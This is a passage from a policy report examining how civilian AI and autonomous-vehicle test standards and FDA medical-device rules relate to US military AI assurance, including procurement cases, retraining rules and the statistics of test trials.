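Engineers using AMLAS have to get the acceptable level of risk from outside the method. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing it on the performance of an existing system, existing standards or the advice of people who know the setting well. A robotaxi company might use the crash record of human drivers. An army could use a commander's view of what losses a supply run justifies and still follow all six stages. This probably makes the method easier for militaries to adopt, because they don't have to accept anyone else's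 idea of what is safe enough.

The original guidance mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, using the example of a delivery vehicle navigating to a goal. The adapted guidance could suit off-road driving, where labelled examples are scarcer, but the researchers had not yet tried it on a physical robot.

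### Who paid for the Adelard templates

The Adelard diagram in the same DoD guidebook comes from work for a military customer, though it looks like another civilian import. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote Adelard's safety case templates under contract to Dstl, the British defence laboratory. They tried out their ideas at two workshops in 2020 with people from Dstl, the defence ministry and outside organisations in the United States and Germany.

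The templates define "acceptably safe" in British defence terms. The responsible officials must sign off the requirements under Defence Standard 00-056, which typically involves showing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The layout broadly follows the three-part safety case often used in British defence projects, which covers what the system must do, why the design does it, and why it will keep doing it in service.

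Some of the templates' content comes from road vehicles. Bloomfield and colleagues mention UL 4600 and PAS 1881, a British specification for automated vehicle trials, as examples of a move towards standards that set goals and let developers choose how to meet them. To judge what a learned sensor can achieve, they looked at traffic light detection results and at why test cars handed control back to people in 2016. But the templates are mostly about how to argue, and their notation has long been common in British safety work.

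One template surrounds a learned component with three guards, which monitor its environment, health and behaviour. Others cover requirements, hazard analysis, sensors and updates. The paper accepts that nobody can show with certainty that a learned component meets its requirements, so it recommends that each project set its own acceptable threshold and define it as clearly as possible.

The paper's two example vehicles are a surveillance drone and a transport vehicle that drives on roads and grass, "not marsh or minefields". Both have only passive defences, such as armour. The paper calls these use cases "rather modest" and says this is partly because the safety of machine learning is hard to justify.

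DoD's use of the Adelard diagram is therefore better evidence that two allies share defence research than that test methods have spread from cars to the military. AMLAS is stronger evidence of that spread, because a civilian university programme developed it with cars and hospitals among its main examples.

### What the Army bought from driving companies

The Army was openly buying testing experience in its first large purchase from the self-driving industry. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked for autonomy software for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, a planned family of uncrewed vehicles to scout and fight alongside crewed ones. According to ASDNews' *DOD Adopting Commercial Technology to Control UGVs* (2022), 33 companies responded, and a panel of DoD experts chose two, Kodiak and Applied Intuition. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Orlowski, the Army's product manager, said that companies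 that had done so much development and testing would "raise the floor on autonomy in the DOD".

Kodiak Robotics (2022), as the company then called itself, announced a 24-month agreement worth $49.9 million. The announcement described what the vehicles should be able to do, such as cross complex terrain, cope with poor GPS and accept remote control, but didn't present the work as meeting any particular road-vehicle standard.

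The Army picked Kodiak for its highway record, but the company still had to find out how much of its technology would transfer to military use. Its chief executive, Don Burnette, told Manufacturing Dive that Kodiak would spend the first year of the two-year contract working out which military needs its existing technology could meet. In the second, it would move the software to other vehicles and take it off-road.

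A technical reason for this is that if Kodiak retrained a highway model to recognise ditches and undergrowth, the earlier proofs and test results would no longer apply to the retrained model, as Ullrich and colleagues point out.

The Army dropped the Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2025 before fielding it, so there was no fielding decision for a civilian pass mark to change.

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) sorts recent techniques by the point in a programme at which an acquisition office might need them. Wigness works at the Army Research Laboratory. She and her co-authors suggest using the results as evidence in a safety case, much as a car company would. They also warn that a model's accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because future data may not resemble past data. This is a particular problem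 for government systems in contested places. The paper is research and doesn't bind acquisition offices.

Companies from the road business are only one group of suppliers. In June 2026 the Marine Corps awarded Overland AI a $20 million production contract for the service's first autonomous ground vehicles (Seck, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, 2026). Overland AI grew out of off-road robotics research at the University of Washington. By October the contract had reached $25 million (Nexithon Technologies, *The First Robot Contract*, 2026). The next batch of work on the ROGUE-Fires launcher went to Oshkosh, a long-standing maker of military trucks (Seapower, *U.S. Marine Corps Expands Autonomous Fires Capability*, 2026). DIU has also looked for kits that would turn existing logistics trucks into uncrewed ones (DefenseScoop, *DIU issues solicitation for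 GEARS program*). A supplier that has never sold a car has less reason to know ISO 26262, so a buyer who wants the standard followed would have to specify it.

### Driverless cars on army bases

Self-driving car test methods fit cars used on bases much more easily. DoD has more than 150,000 non-tactical vehicles, the sedans, vans and pickups that carry people and supplies around its installations. Most of them sit idle for 22 or 23 hours a day. DIU (2026) asked for "consumer-proven" technology for this fleet. The request covers paved and well-kept unpaved roads and does not require off-road ability for now.

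DIU requires companies to have shown at least "Level 2+" commercially by the time they apply, and to have a credible path to level 4 on public roads within one to two years. J3016, the industry standard, has no level 2+. Car companies use the term for driver assistance that seems better than the rest of level 2, so DIU has borrowed terms from the industry's marketing as well as its standard.

DIU has borrowed methods too. It wants to know how often a person has to intervene and how far the cars drive between disengagements, when the automated system gives up control. California has long collected disengagement reports from companies that test there. The companies in the pilot on the bases are to extend the cars' autonomy "as the safety case matures".

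Contract requirements are harder to judge. One of the desired attributes listed for a prize competition is that the vehicles "adhere to established commercial automotive and autonomous vehicle safety standards". Each company can decide which standards count, so an applicant could offer to meet ISO 26262 alone or all seven. DIU may have been more specific in its agreements with the finalists, where a named standard would be binding.

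DIU sets no acceptance threshold. It asks companies to "minimize" interventions and increase the average distance between disengagements, but gives no figure for either. Government evaluators and future users judge the results. Even with a threshold, a small fleet on a pilot of three or four months would drive too few miles to prove that it was safer than human drivers.

Nieberg (2026) reported in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that five teams had reached the bases by November. One is Applied Intuition. Two others each pair a defence supplier with a civilian self-driving company: Forterra with May Mobility, which runs robotaxis, and Overland AI with Gatik, which runs delivery trucks.

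At Fort Benning in Georgia, teams first drive the vehicles manually to map the approved routes, then test the automated driving with a safety driver on board, and only then run the vehicles empty. The routes avoid the airfield, ammunition supply points and tactical compounds. Robotaxi companies follow much the same routine when they enter a new city. The Army's vendors already worked this way, so the Army didn't have to invent the routine or find it in a standard.

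*Fort Benning Taxi Service* was an earlier, similar proposal from Columbus State University to the US Department of Transportation. The university planned to run self-driving taxis at Fort Benning with a company called Voyage, using Voyage's Open Autonomous Safety library, a published set of scenarios, requirements and test tools. A company's test library could thus have reached an army base through a civilian transport grant, with no defence procurement rule involved.

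Evidence from the current military pilot may also support civilian deployment. DIU tells applicants that they could demonstrate level 4 driving on a base before regulators approve it for public roads. A company could then cite those miles in the safety case for its civilian service.

### One supply truck, two operating domains

A supply truck is probably the best test of how far the road standards apply in the field. It does a job that civilian trucks also do, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it because it is unarmed. ISO 34503 sorts the conditions a vehicle might meet into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which are mostly other traffic. Here is an invented operational design domain for one truck, first on a public road and then on a route an enemy can reach.

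| Attribute | Public road | Contested route | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Paved, with at most 5 cm of water | Gravel or mud, with fords up to 50 cm deep | Yes, with new limits |
| Slope | Up to 8% | Up to 30% | Yes, with new limits |
| Lanes and signs | Marked lanes, working signals | No markings; signs missing or moved | Partly |
| Air | Rain or light fog, visibility over 200 m | Same, plus dust and smoke, visibility over 50 m | Yes, with new limits |
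| Light | Day or night, with headlights | Night without visible headlights | Partly |
| Position and communications | GPS, with gaps of up to 30 seconds | Jamming for hours, false GPS signals | Partly |
| Speed | Up to 90 km/h | Up to 40 km/h | Yes, with new limits |
| Other road users | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians | Same, plus armoured vehicles and people trying to stop the truck | Partly |
| Enemy weapons | None | Drones expected; engineers have cleared the route of mines within six hours | No civilian counterpart |
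| Detectability | No limit | Radar, lidar and radio off on named stretches | No civilian counterpart |

The document's format transfers well. An Army engineer could keep the first eight rows and have a much better specification than "off-road capable". But the permitted values change in all eight, so most of the public-road test results no longer apply. Switching off the lidar is a bigger problem, because the truck may lose the sensor that much of its earlier safety argument relied on.

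A bigger difference is that an enemy, unlike the weather, can respond to the specification. If an enemy learns that the truck always stops for a person in the road, he can put a person there. Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University said in Defense News' *Stop following me! Army seeks safe path to truly autonomous vehicles* that adversaries may deliberately make their movements hard to predict. The Adelard templates allow for unfriendly people near the vehicle, but say that a project may need a separate analysis of the threats before deciding whether to deploy.

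When a level 4 truck on a highway leaves its operational design domain, it pulls over, and civilian testers count this as a success. Ellis and colleagues note that for a commercial vehicle, a needless stop is probably less serious than hitting a pedestrian. On the contested route, a stopped truck may be an easy target and block every truck behind it. Military testers would need a different definition of a safe outcome, and ISO 34503 doesn't contain one because it only describes conditions.

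The gap exists in the other direction too. Military Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021) describes 80 Army trucks fitted with a kit that lets them follow a lead vehicle. Soldiers at Fort Polk were using 60 of them. The kit had worked on 21 kinds of vehicle, but the soldiers couldn't take the trucks through a town because the trucks would not stop at stop signs.

### Did the military get there first?

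When DIU announced the base-car competition, it traced the American driverless car industry partly to DARPA's Grand Challenge races, and the dates support this. In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. The best entry drove less than eight miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University won $2 million. The 2007 race was held on mock city streets at a closed air force base, where six vehicles finished a 60-mile course. Google hired leading engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the project that became Waymo.

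Military funding came first, and the people trained with it went on to build the civilian industry. The test standards, however, came from civilian sources. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics in industry. ISO 34503 builds on a British specification for automated vehicles. J3016 appeared in 2014, after German and US road authorities had published their own levels of automation. Even DARPA's 2007 pass mark was partly based on civilian rules, since the vehicles had to obey California traffic law.

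Some military research did come before the road standards. A 1978 MIT report on undersea robots, funded by the US Navy's research office, set out ten levels of automation. UL 4600's main author, Philip Koopman, had worked on the safety of an uncrewed Army vehicle before he worked on the standard. These links make it hard to call the road standards purely civilian, but they don't show that the standards were copied from a military test. A race would have been a poor model anyway, because it shows only that a vehicle completed one course on one day.

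TerraMax, a military truck from Oshkosh, was one of the five vehicles that finished DARPA's desert course in 2005. Oshkosh now builds ROGUE-Fires, a driverless launcher, and may have learned some of what it knows about testing it from that course rather than from the car industry.

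## Do medical device rules influence how military AI is assured?

Medicine is one of the few fields in which a civilian regulator can keep a product from American troops. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and military hospitals mostly buy under the same rules as civilian ones. The FDA has no authority over weapons, so medical standards could influence weapons only if DoD chose to imitate those standards, and there is little evidence that it has.

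### Battlefield scanners and the FDA

Under US law, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or other conditions. A program that detects bleeding on soldiers' head scans is therefore a medical device, while one that detects tanks in drone footage is not, even if both use the same kind of neural network.

The law requires the maker of the head-scan program to follow some civilian standards. In February 2026 the FDA's quality rules for device makers began to incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. A company that sells the program to an Army hospital must therefore generally follow ISO 13485, even if its contract doesn't mention it. The FDA also applies an acceptance threshold when it judges whether the program is safe and effective enough to sell. Civilian rules thus reach the fourth level of spillover,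 though only for medical products.

In 2017, Congress nearly let DoD authorise unapproved medical products by itself, for emergency use by troops abroad, through a provision in that year's defence bill. DoD had waited years for the FDA to approve freeze-dried plasma, which medics can carry without a refrigerator and which French forces already used. The FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, pushed for the provision's rejection, Brennan reported in *House Adds Provision to Allow DoD to Approve Medical Products* (2017). Five former commissioners from both parties warned that the provision would probably increase the risks to military personnel, according to LexBlog's *New legislation increases access to medical products for military applications* (2017).

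The provision stayed in the defence bill, so Congress passed a second bill to repeal it. The President signed both on 12 December 2017, and DoD held its new power for only hours, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Public Law 115-92* (2018).

Under the second bill, Public Law 115-92, only the FDA can authorise emergency use, but DoD can request it in more situations and get faster reviews. The older rules for military emergencies covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents. *Public Law (PL) 115-92*, from the Army's medical research command (USAMRDC), explains that the law added other agents that pose an imminent, life-threatening and specific risk to US forces, which can include bullets and bombs. In July 2018 the FDA authorised the French plasma for military use.

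An emergency authorisation requires weaker evidence than ordinary approval. The FDA needs reason to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Congress therefore kept the civilian regulator in charge but let it accept weaker evidence in more military cases.

### How ISO 14971 would treat a missed bleed

Makers of medical devices usually manage risk under ISO 14971. Suppose a program at a field hospital sorts head scans so that a doctor sees the most urgent ones first. (The example and its figures are invented.) The maker would work through roughly these steps:

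1. **Hazard**, a potential source of harm. The program can miss bleeding in the brain.
2. **Hazardous situation**, in which someone meets the hazard. A patient with a bleed goes to the back of the queue. The maker expects this in one scan in 2,000.
3. **Harm**, the injury itself. One in 20 of those patients dies or suffers brain damage while waiting. Multiplying the two figures gives one serious harm per 40,000 scans.
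4. **Control**. The maker changes the program so that every scan moves to the front after 20 minutes, however low it first ranked. This cuts the second figure to one in 200 and the risk to one in 400,000.
5. **Residual risk**, which is whatever remains. The maker compares it with a limit that it set at the start.

The maker must also check that the control hasn't created new risks, such as delaying another urgent patient. If the remaining risk is above the limit and no further control is practical, the maker can weigh it against the medical benefit. A hospital with no brain specialist might gain enough from the program to justify a risk that a large city hospital would reject. After the sale, the maker keeps collecting data and revises its risk estimates.

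ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to set a limit on acceptable risk but, like AMLAS, does not specify what that limit should be. MIL-STD-882E has no separate step for weighing benefits against risks, although the official who accepts a risk presumably considers the mission.

BS/AAMI 34971 is a guide to using this process for machine learning. The British Standards Institution (BSI) and AAMI, an American association for medical instrumentation, published it in 2023. It leaves the process unchanged and concentrates on risks that AI creates or makes worse, according to BSI's *Consultation on new guidelines for the application of ISO 14971*. One such risk for the head-scan program is that the training scans came mostly from elderly civilians who had fallen, while the patients are 20-year-olds injured by explosions. AAMI (2023) reports that the FDA had already recognised the 2022 document the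 guide is based on. ISO has written similar guidance on topics including data management, unwanted bias and information security.

IEC 62304 covers the software itself. The maker assumes that the software will fail, then asks what harm could still result after any safeguards outside the software have taken effect. The software is in class A if no unacceptable risk remains, class B if someone could suffer a minor injury, and class C if someone could die or be seriously injured. The head-scan program would probably be in class C, unless a doctor promptly read every scan anyway. Class C software needs a detailed design for each unit of code, while class A software needs neither that nor unit testing.

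This looks much like the way MIL-STD-882E combines severity with how much the software controls, but the US military can't have learned the idea from the medical standard. IEC 62304 first appeared in 2006, and an earlier edition of the military standard, MIL-STD-882C, already combined the two in 1993.

### What the 2025 framework took from medicine

The clearest link between medical standards and military AI in general is the assurance framework that Kapusta and colleagues proposed in 2025. The seven-person team, including five people who worked in DoD's AI office, wanted DoD's safety, cybersecurity and legal reviewers to work together. When they work separately, a safety board might find a robot mechanically reliable without noticing that a printed pattern could fool its camera and cause a dangerous manoeuvre. Separate reviews also make developers repeat tests.

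Their solution is to build everything around one claim: that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk. The work has three phases. For a model that finds patrol boats in drone images, it might go like this:

- **Prepare.** The developer describes the mission, the model and its foreseeable misuse, then splits the main claim into smaller ones. One might be that the model finds 95% of patrol boats in daylight. The developer also settles what evidence each claim needs and who will judge it.
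- **Establish.** Testers look for problems, developers fix them, and testers check the fixes. The cycle repeats until the people responsible accept the argument.
- **Maintain.** Once the model is in use, the team watches for declining performance. It reassesses the model at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk appears.

The 95% is invented, because the framework sets no level of performance or risk.

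Kapusta and colleagues list ISO 14971 and BS/AAMI 34971 among the works that informed them, and say that they "made use of" IEC 62304 and several other safety standards. They don't say what they took from any of the three, and little in the result seems distinctively medical. They define hazard, mishap and harm, but not ISO 14971's "hazardous situation". They include no formal step for weighing residual risk against benefit, and no software safety classes like those in IEC 62304. ISO 14971 defines "harm" and MIL-STD-882E doesn't, so the term may have come from ISO 14971, but several other ISO safety standards they cite also define it.

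The DoD framework was more likely modeled on a process for assuring AI that MITRE published in 2024, which Kapusta also co-wrote. The framework shares MITRE's emphasis on risk management, several of its definitions and the idea of an assurance plan. Medical standards may have influenced the MITRE process, but in the DoD framework they are general background, somewhere between the levels of term and method.

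The paper names no programme that has used the framework, and it is unclear whether any has done so since. The paper says practical use would need more detail on the steps and on how they fit existing DoD processes, and it leaves templates and worked examples to future work.

### Approving an update before it exists

Medical regulators also had to decide what to do when a company retrains an approved model. Under the ordinary rules, a maker needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This works less well for a model that could improve every month than for a device like a pacemaker.

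The FDA proposed an alternative in April 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future updates when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later release those updates without applying again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and an earlier final version dates from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

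1. A description of the changes, which should be few, specific and testable.
2. A protocol for making them. It covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

One of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Under the plan, the maker can retrain the software on new X-rays and release the update without a new application if the new version detects a specified higher share of misplaced tubes. The retrained version meets this target, so hospitals get the update. The maker then finds that the same images can also train the software to detect collapsed lungs just as accurately. Adding this use requires a new application because the plan doesn't cover it.

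The maker has to follow the agreed method as well as reach the agreed result. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge its recommendations against a different reference from the one in the protocol. That company needs a new application too.

The FDA's guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan is legally binding. If a company departs from its plan, selling the device generally becomes unlawful, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, though it suggests that makers clearly limit how far those updates can go.

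### The same retraining under two sets of rules

DoD's rules for retrained models come mainly from Directive 3000.09, by DoD (2023), and the operational testers' Manual 5000.101, by DoD (2024).

Suppose a company retrains a detection model on 10,000 new images. In one case the model finds misplaced feeding tubes. In the other it picks out patrol boats for an autonomous weapon that senior officials have already approved. (The percentages are invented.)

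| Step | Feeding tubes, under an FDA plan | Patrol boats, under DoD rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | The maker specifies the retraining, the tests and the pass mark, and the FDA authorises them | The programme plans its monitoring and decides what will trigger new tests |
| Test images | The maker keeps them apart from the training images and generally gets them from other hospitals | Testers keep an independent set that the developers never see |
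| Retesting | The maker runs the agreed tests | Testers check that critical safety features still work, and the operational test director can order more |
| Pass mark for the update | Agreed in advance, such as a rise from 90% to 93% of misplaced tubes found | No duty to agree one in advance |
| The model passes | The maker releases it and updates the instructions | The programme can field it if the original approval still covers it |
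| The model learns a new task | Collapsed lungs: new application | Another class of ship: probably a new senior review |
| Someone skips the tests | The FDA can seize the device or go to court | An official has broken an internal order, and the company is liable only under its contract |

The two systems are most alike in the second-to-last case. The FDA asks whether the device still has the same intended use, and DoD asks, among other things, whether the weapon still has the same intended targets. Both systems make it easier to improve a model at its existing task than to give it a new one.

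The FDA and DoD differ most in timing. The FDA authorises a particular change before anyone makes it. DoD decides afterwards whether the weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one, and the directive does not quantify "substantially". A programme manager may have to argue about whether a retrained model meets that threshold while the enemy is already using a new decoy.

DoD could probably copy the FDA's approach without rewriting the directive. The officials who approve a weapon could also approve a short list of expected updates, each with its own test and pass mark. That would allow the quick updates Hegseth wants while setting the standard before anyone was in a hurry. It would work well for foreseeable changes, such as adding pictures of known ships in bad weather, but less well for a decoy nobody has seen yet, since an enemy has no reason to limit itself to changes listed in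 the plan. The manual allows for this to some extent, because the independent test images must include unfamiliar examples and may include misleading ones, whereas the FDA mainly wants test data that represent the expected patients.

### Similar rules, no citation

None of the three defence documents most likely to cite the FDA's plan does so. The directive's references are all military. The manual lists DoD documents and US statutes, with nothing from the FDA, ISO or IEC. Kapusta and colleagues cite medical standards but never mention the FDA's plan. The military rule resembles the medical one, but these documents do not show that the medical rule influenced it. Some other DoD document may cite the plan.

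The dates also make it unlikely that DoD borrowed from the FDA. The original directive, DoD (2012), came more than six years before the FDA's first proposal. It already required testers to check that critical safety features still worked after any change, and to test new operating states. The FDA doesn't seem to have borrowed from DoD either. It traces its approach to its own earlier rules on device changes and to the work of an international forum of medical regulators. Both agencies probably started from the ordinary engineering habit of retesting software after changing it.

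The FDA's guidance and DoD's manual use the same sentence to define AI, as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The FDA took the definition from a presidential order of October 2023, which had taken it from a federal statute. DoD's testers presumably used one of those sources, so the shared wording isn't evidence that they had read the medical guidance.

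Elsewhere the FDA's and DoD's vocabularies conflict. Engineers often use a separate batch of data to adjust a model before its final test, and many call this "validation" data. The FDA calls it "tuning" data and states that it does not use "validation" in this sense. DoD's manual, published in the same month as the FDA's first final guidance, calls it the validation dataset.

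## Where do civilian test standards not fit weapons, and can borrowing them lower the bar?

The FDA can ask for test data that represent the expected patients because patients don't alter their scans to fool the software. Civilian testing depends on many assumptions like this one, and at least five of them fail in war. Militaries can fill some of the gaps, but a system can also pass a borrowed civilian test and then be used in a situation the test never covered.

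### An enemy who studies the system

Pedestrians usually aren't trying to defeat a robotaxi's software, but an enemy will look for whatever fools a weapon's software and use it everywhere. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that human operators differ from one another, which gives a fleet some protection against failing all in the same way. Copies of a trained model are identical, so a paint pattern that hides one truck from one drone will probably hide every truck painted that way from every drone that runs the model.

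Civilian engineers do plan for some attackers. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is mainly about people breaking into a vehicle's electronics, but a decoy can fool a weapon without breaking into its electronics.

The military answer is for testers to attack AI systems as an enemy would. DoD's operational test office planned to do this, much as its cyber teams already attacked networks, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) tests AI. At the time, the office had no teams of its own for attacking AI. An official also raised the idea of keeping a secret reserve of training data so engineers could rebuild a model if an enemy corrupted the original data.

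Testers can only simulate the enemy behaviour they know about. John Shanahan, the retired general who ran DoD's first AI centre, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that "the adversary always gets a vote". He expects wartime updates within hours or days, and suggested training people in combat units to test those updates on the spot.

### Conditions nobody can list in advance

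A robotaxi company can map a city before it starts service there, but Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that it is almost impossible to collect data covering every aspect of a battlefield, where the terrain varies and civilians come and go. Developers therefore use stand-ins for the missing data, which can fail badly. One Israeli algorithm reportedly estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

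A military can respond by limiting where it uses a system, as carmakers do with an operational design domain, and by measuring what happens beyond those limits. Lohn's experiments are mildly encouraging because the models he tested got worse gradually as the inputs became less like their training data. Testers could therefore train a model on clear images, test it on increasingly smoky ones, and find the point at which it becomes too unreliable to use.

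This works for smoke because someone anticipated it. Developers can also try to build software that detects unfamiliar inputs, but Lohn notes that this helps most when the system has a safe fallback, such as a human driver. A jammed drone may be unable to reach a human.

### When harm is the purpose

An international guide for writers of safety standards defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", but a missile must endanger someone to be useful. Directive 3000.09 deals with this by setting the goal of minimising unintended engagements while still meeting the mission, so testers can count intended and unintended harm separately.

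The two counts pull against each other. In an invented case, software gives each boat a score and recommends an attack above a certain cut-off:

| Cut-off | Enemy boats it attacks | Fishing boats it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 95 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Automatic emergency brakes involve a similar choice between missing a pedestrian and braking for a shadow, so civilian methods could help testers fill in such a table. But an admiral can't use those methods to choose a row, because no car standard puts a value on sinking an enemy boat.

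Even if the system recognises the boat correctly, the attack may still be unlawful, because a commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers can build safeguards for that judgement into software at all, so a recognition test covers only part of what could go wrong.

### No outside regulator and little liability

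Lohn lists lawsuits and recalls, alongside testing, among the things that keep civilian products safe. This helps explain why a standard such as ISO 21448 can let each company set its own acceptance criteria, since a company that sets them too low may later face lawsuits or recalls.

Defence suppliers face much less of this pressure. American soldiers generally can't sue their government for injuries in service. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, contractors also have a legal defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. Foreign civilians have even less chance in an American court. A standard that lets the supplier set the acceptance criteria is therefore weaker in a defence contract than in a civilian one, even with the same wording.

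Militaries have other checks. Lawyers review weapons, GAO audits programmes, and a buyer can withhold payment, as the Air Force did with its tanker. The services also have a strong interest in avoiding weapons that kill their own people. But none of these checks is quite like the FDA, which can keep a product off the market against its maker's wishes. The Defense Secretary can demand that a system reach the field quickly and can also cut the office that tests it.

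### Accidents that stay secret

After a civil air accident, investigators usually publish what went wrong, so other manufacturers can test for it. With military AI, companies often keep their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them. GAO had to choose the DoD projects for its study of AI purchases from a classified list of more than 200. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the government and AI companies were working on secret safety measures.

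The military can share an accident with its testers without making it public. The services already investigate their own crashes and share the findings internally, and the Air Force publishes many of its accident reports. DoD could probably share AI failures internally too, through a classified database. But civilian standards committees wouldn't see that database, so the next editions of their standards would leave out whatever the military had discovered.

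### How many trials are enough?

Even without secrecy and enemies, testing can provide only limited evidence. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe, and the same calculation works for weapons.

Suppose R is the probability that a car gets through one mile without a fatal crash. If every mile is independent, the probability of n clean miles in a row is R<sup>n</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that a car is better than some limit, testers need a run so long that a car exactly at the limit would complete it only 5% of the time. That means R<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives:

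n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For small rates, the answer is roughly three divided by the rate.

| What testers want to show, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers in 2013) | 275 million miles |
| Unintended engagement in fewer than 1 in 100 trials | 299 trials |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 trials |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 trials |

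A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could drive enough test miles to demonstrate that self-driving cars were safe before putting them on sale. That is still true, but large fleets can now accumulate the miles afterwards. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. Strictly speaking, though, the count restarts whenever the company significantly changes the software.

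The number of trials needed for weapons looks more manageable. At ten trials a day, 2,995 trials take about 300 days, though one failure raises the requirement to about 4,740. Even a weapon that passes may not be very safe. If it attacks something it wasn't meant to hit once in every 1,000 uses, a force that uses it 10,000 times should expect about ten such attacks.

Borrowed civilian conventions can weaken these figures. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes only 693 trials without a failure, and a weapon whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass half the time.

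The choice of unit matters even more. Some industrial safety levels set a limit on failures per use, and others on failures per hour. A camera system that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, it makes 36 mistakes an hour, so a per-use limit that suits an emergency stop button would be far too loose for a drone that searches continuously.

### Why a clean record can mislead

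The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers collect 3,000 images of boats on 50 flights. If the model's success depends mostly on the light and weather on each flight, the testers have something closer to 50 trials than 3,000. Fifty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 17.

It also assumes that the trials represent real use. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing only when it meets a certain decoy, which fools it 5% of the time. If decoys appear in one test in 1,000, the failure rate in testing is 1 in 20,000, and the weapon has about an 86% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a mistake. If the enemy then learns about the decoy and puts it in half of all encounters, the same weapon's failure rate rises to 1 in 40, which is 500 times worse.

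More trials of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the enemy chooses the mix of encounters. Testers can instead report a separate failure rate for each kind of encounter, including those with known decoys. They would then need 2,995 trials without a failure for each kind, and they still couldn't estimate the failure rate for a decoy they haven't seen.

Simulation is the usual way to get more trials, but it helps only as far as somebody has checked it against reality. Suppose a weapon makes no mistakes in a million simulated engagements, and the simulator's predictions match the results of 299 live trials. The live trials show only that the simulator is wrong less than 1% of the time. A failure that the simulator can't reproduce could still happen in almost one engagement in 100, and another million simulated runs wouldn't lower that figure.

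Engineers can do better than this by checking the parts of a simulator separately. A radar model that works for many known objects at many ranges will probably work for another object. People's behaviour is harder to check. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described how the Pentagon's dogfighting AI beat a human pilot in simulation, but was repeatedly switched off by safety pilots in a real aircraft, often because of the same unusual manoeuvres that had excited its developers.

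Combining components can also reduce the number of trials needed. If two detectors are each wrong in 1 case in 100, and a weapon fires only when both agree, the pair's error rate could be 1 in 10,000. Testers might then need only a few hundred trials of each detector instead of nearly 30,000 of the pair. But this works only if the detectors fail independently. The chipmaker NVIDIA told the National Academies committee that two neural networks can fail for the same reason, so it is unsafe to multiply their failure rates. It preferred to pair a network with conventional rules. An enemy can also deliberately make both detectors fail at once, for example with smoke that blocks both ordinary and infrared cameras.

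### The argument that borrowing weakens military testing

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies are replacing strict safety engineering with weaker methods under the same names. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They criticize the companies' own frameworks rather than consensus standards such as ISO 26262. They want the military to keep using older safety engineering, much of which civilian industries share.

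Khlaaf and Myers West start with who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War, suggested that nuclear power should expose a person to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, close to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both measure the risks and decide whether they are acceptable.

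They give two main examples of changed meanings:

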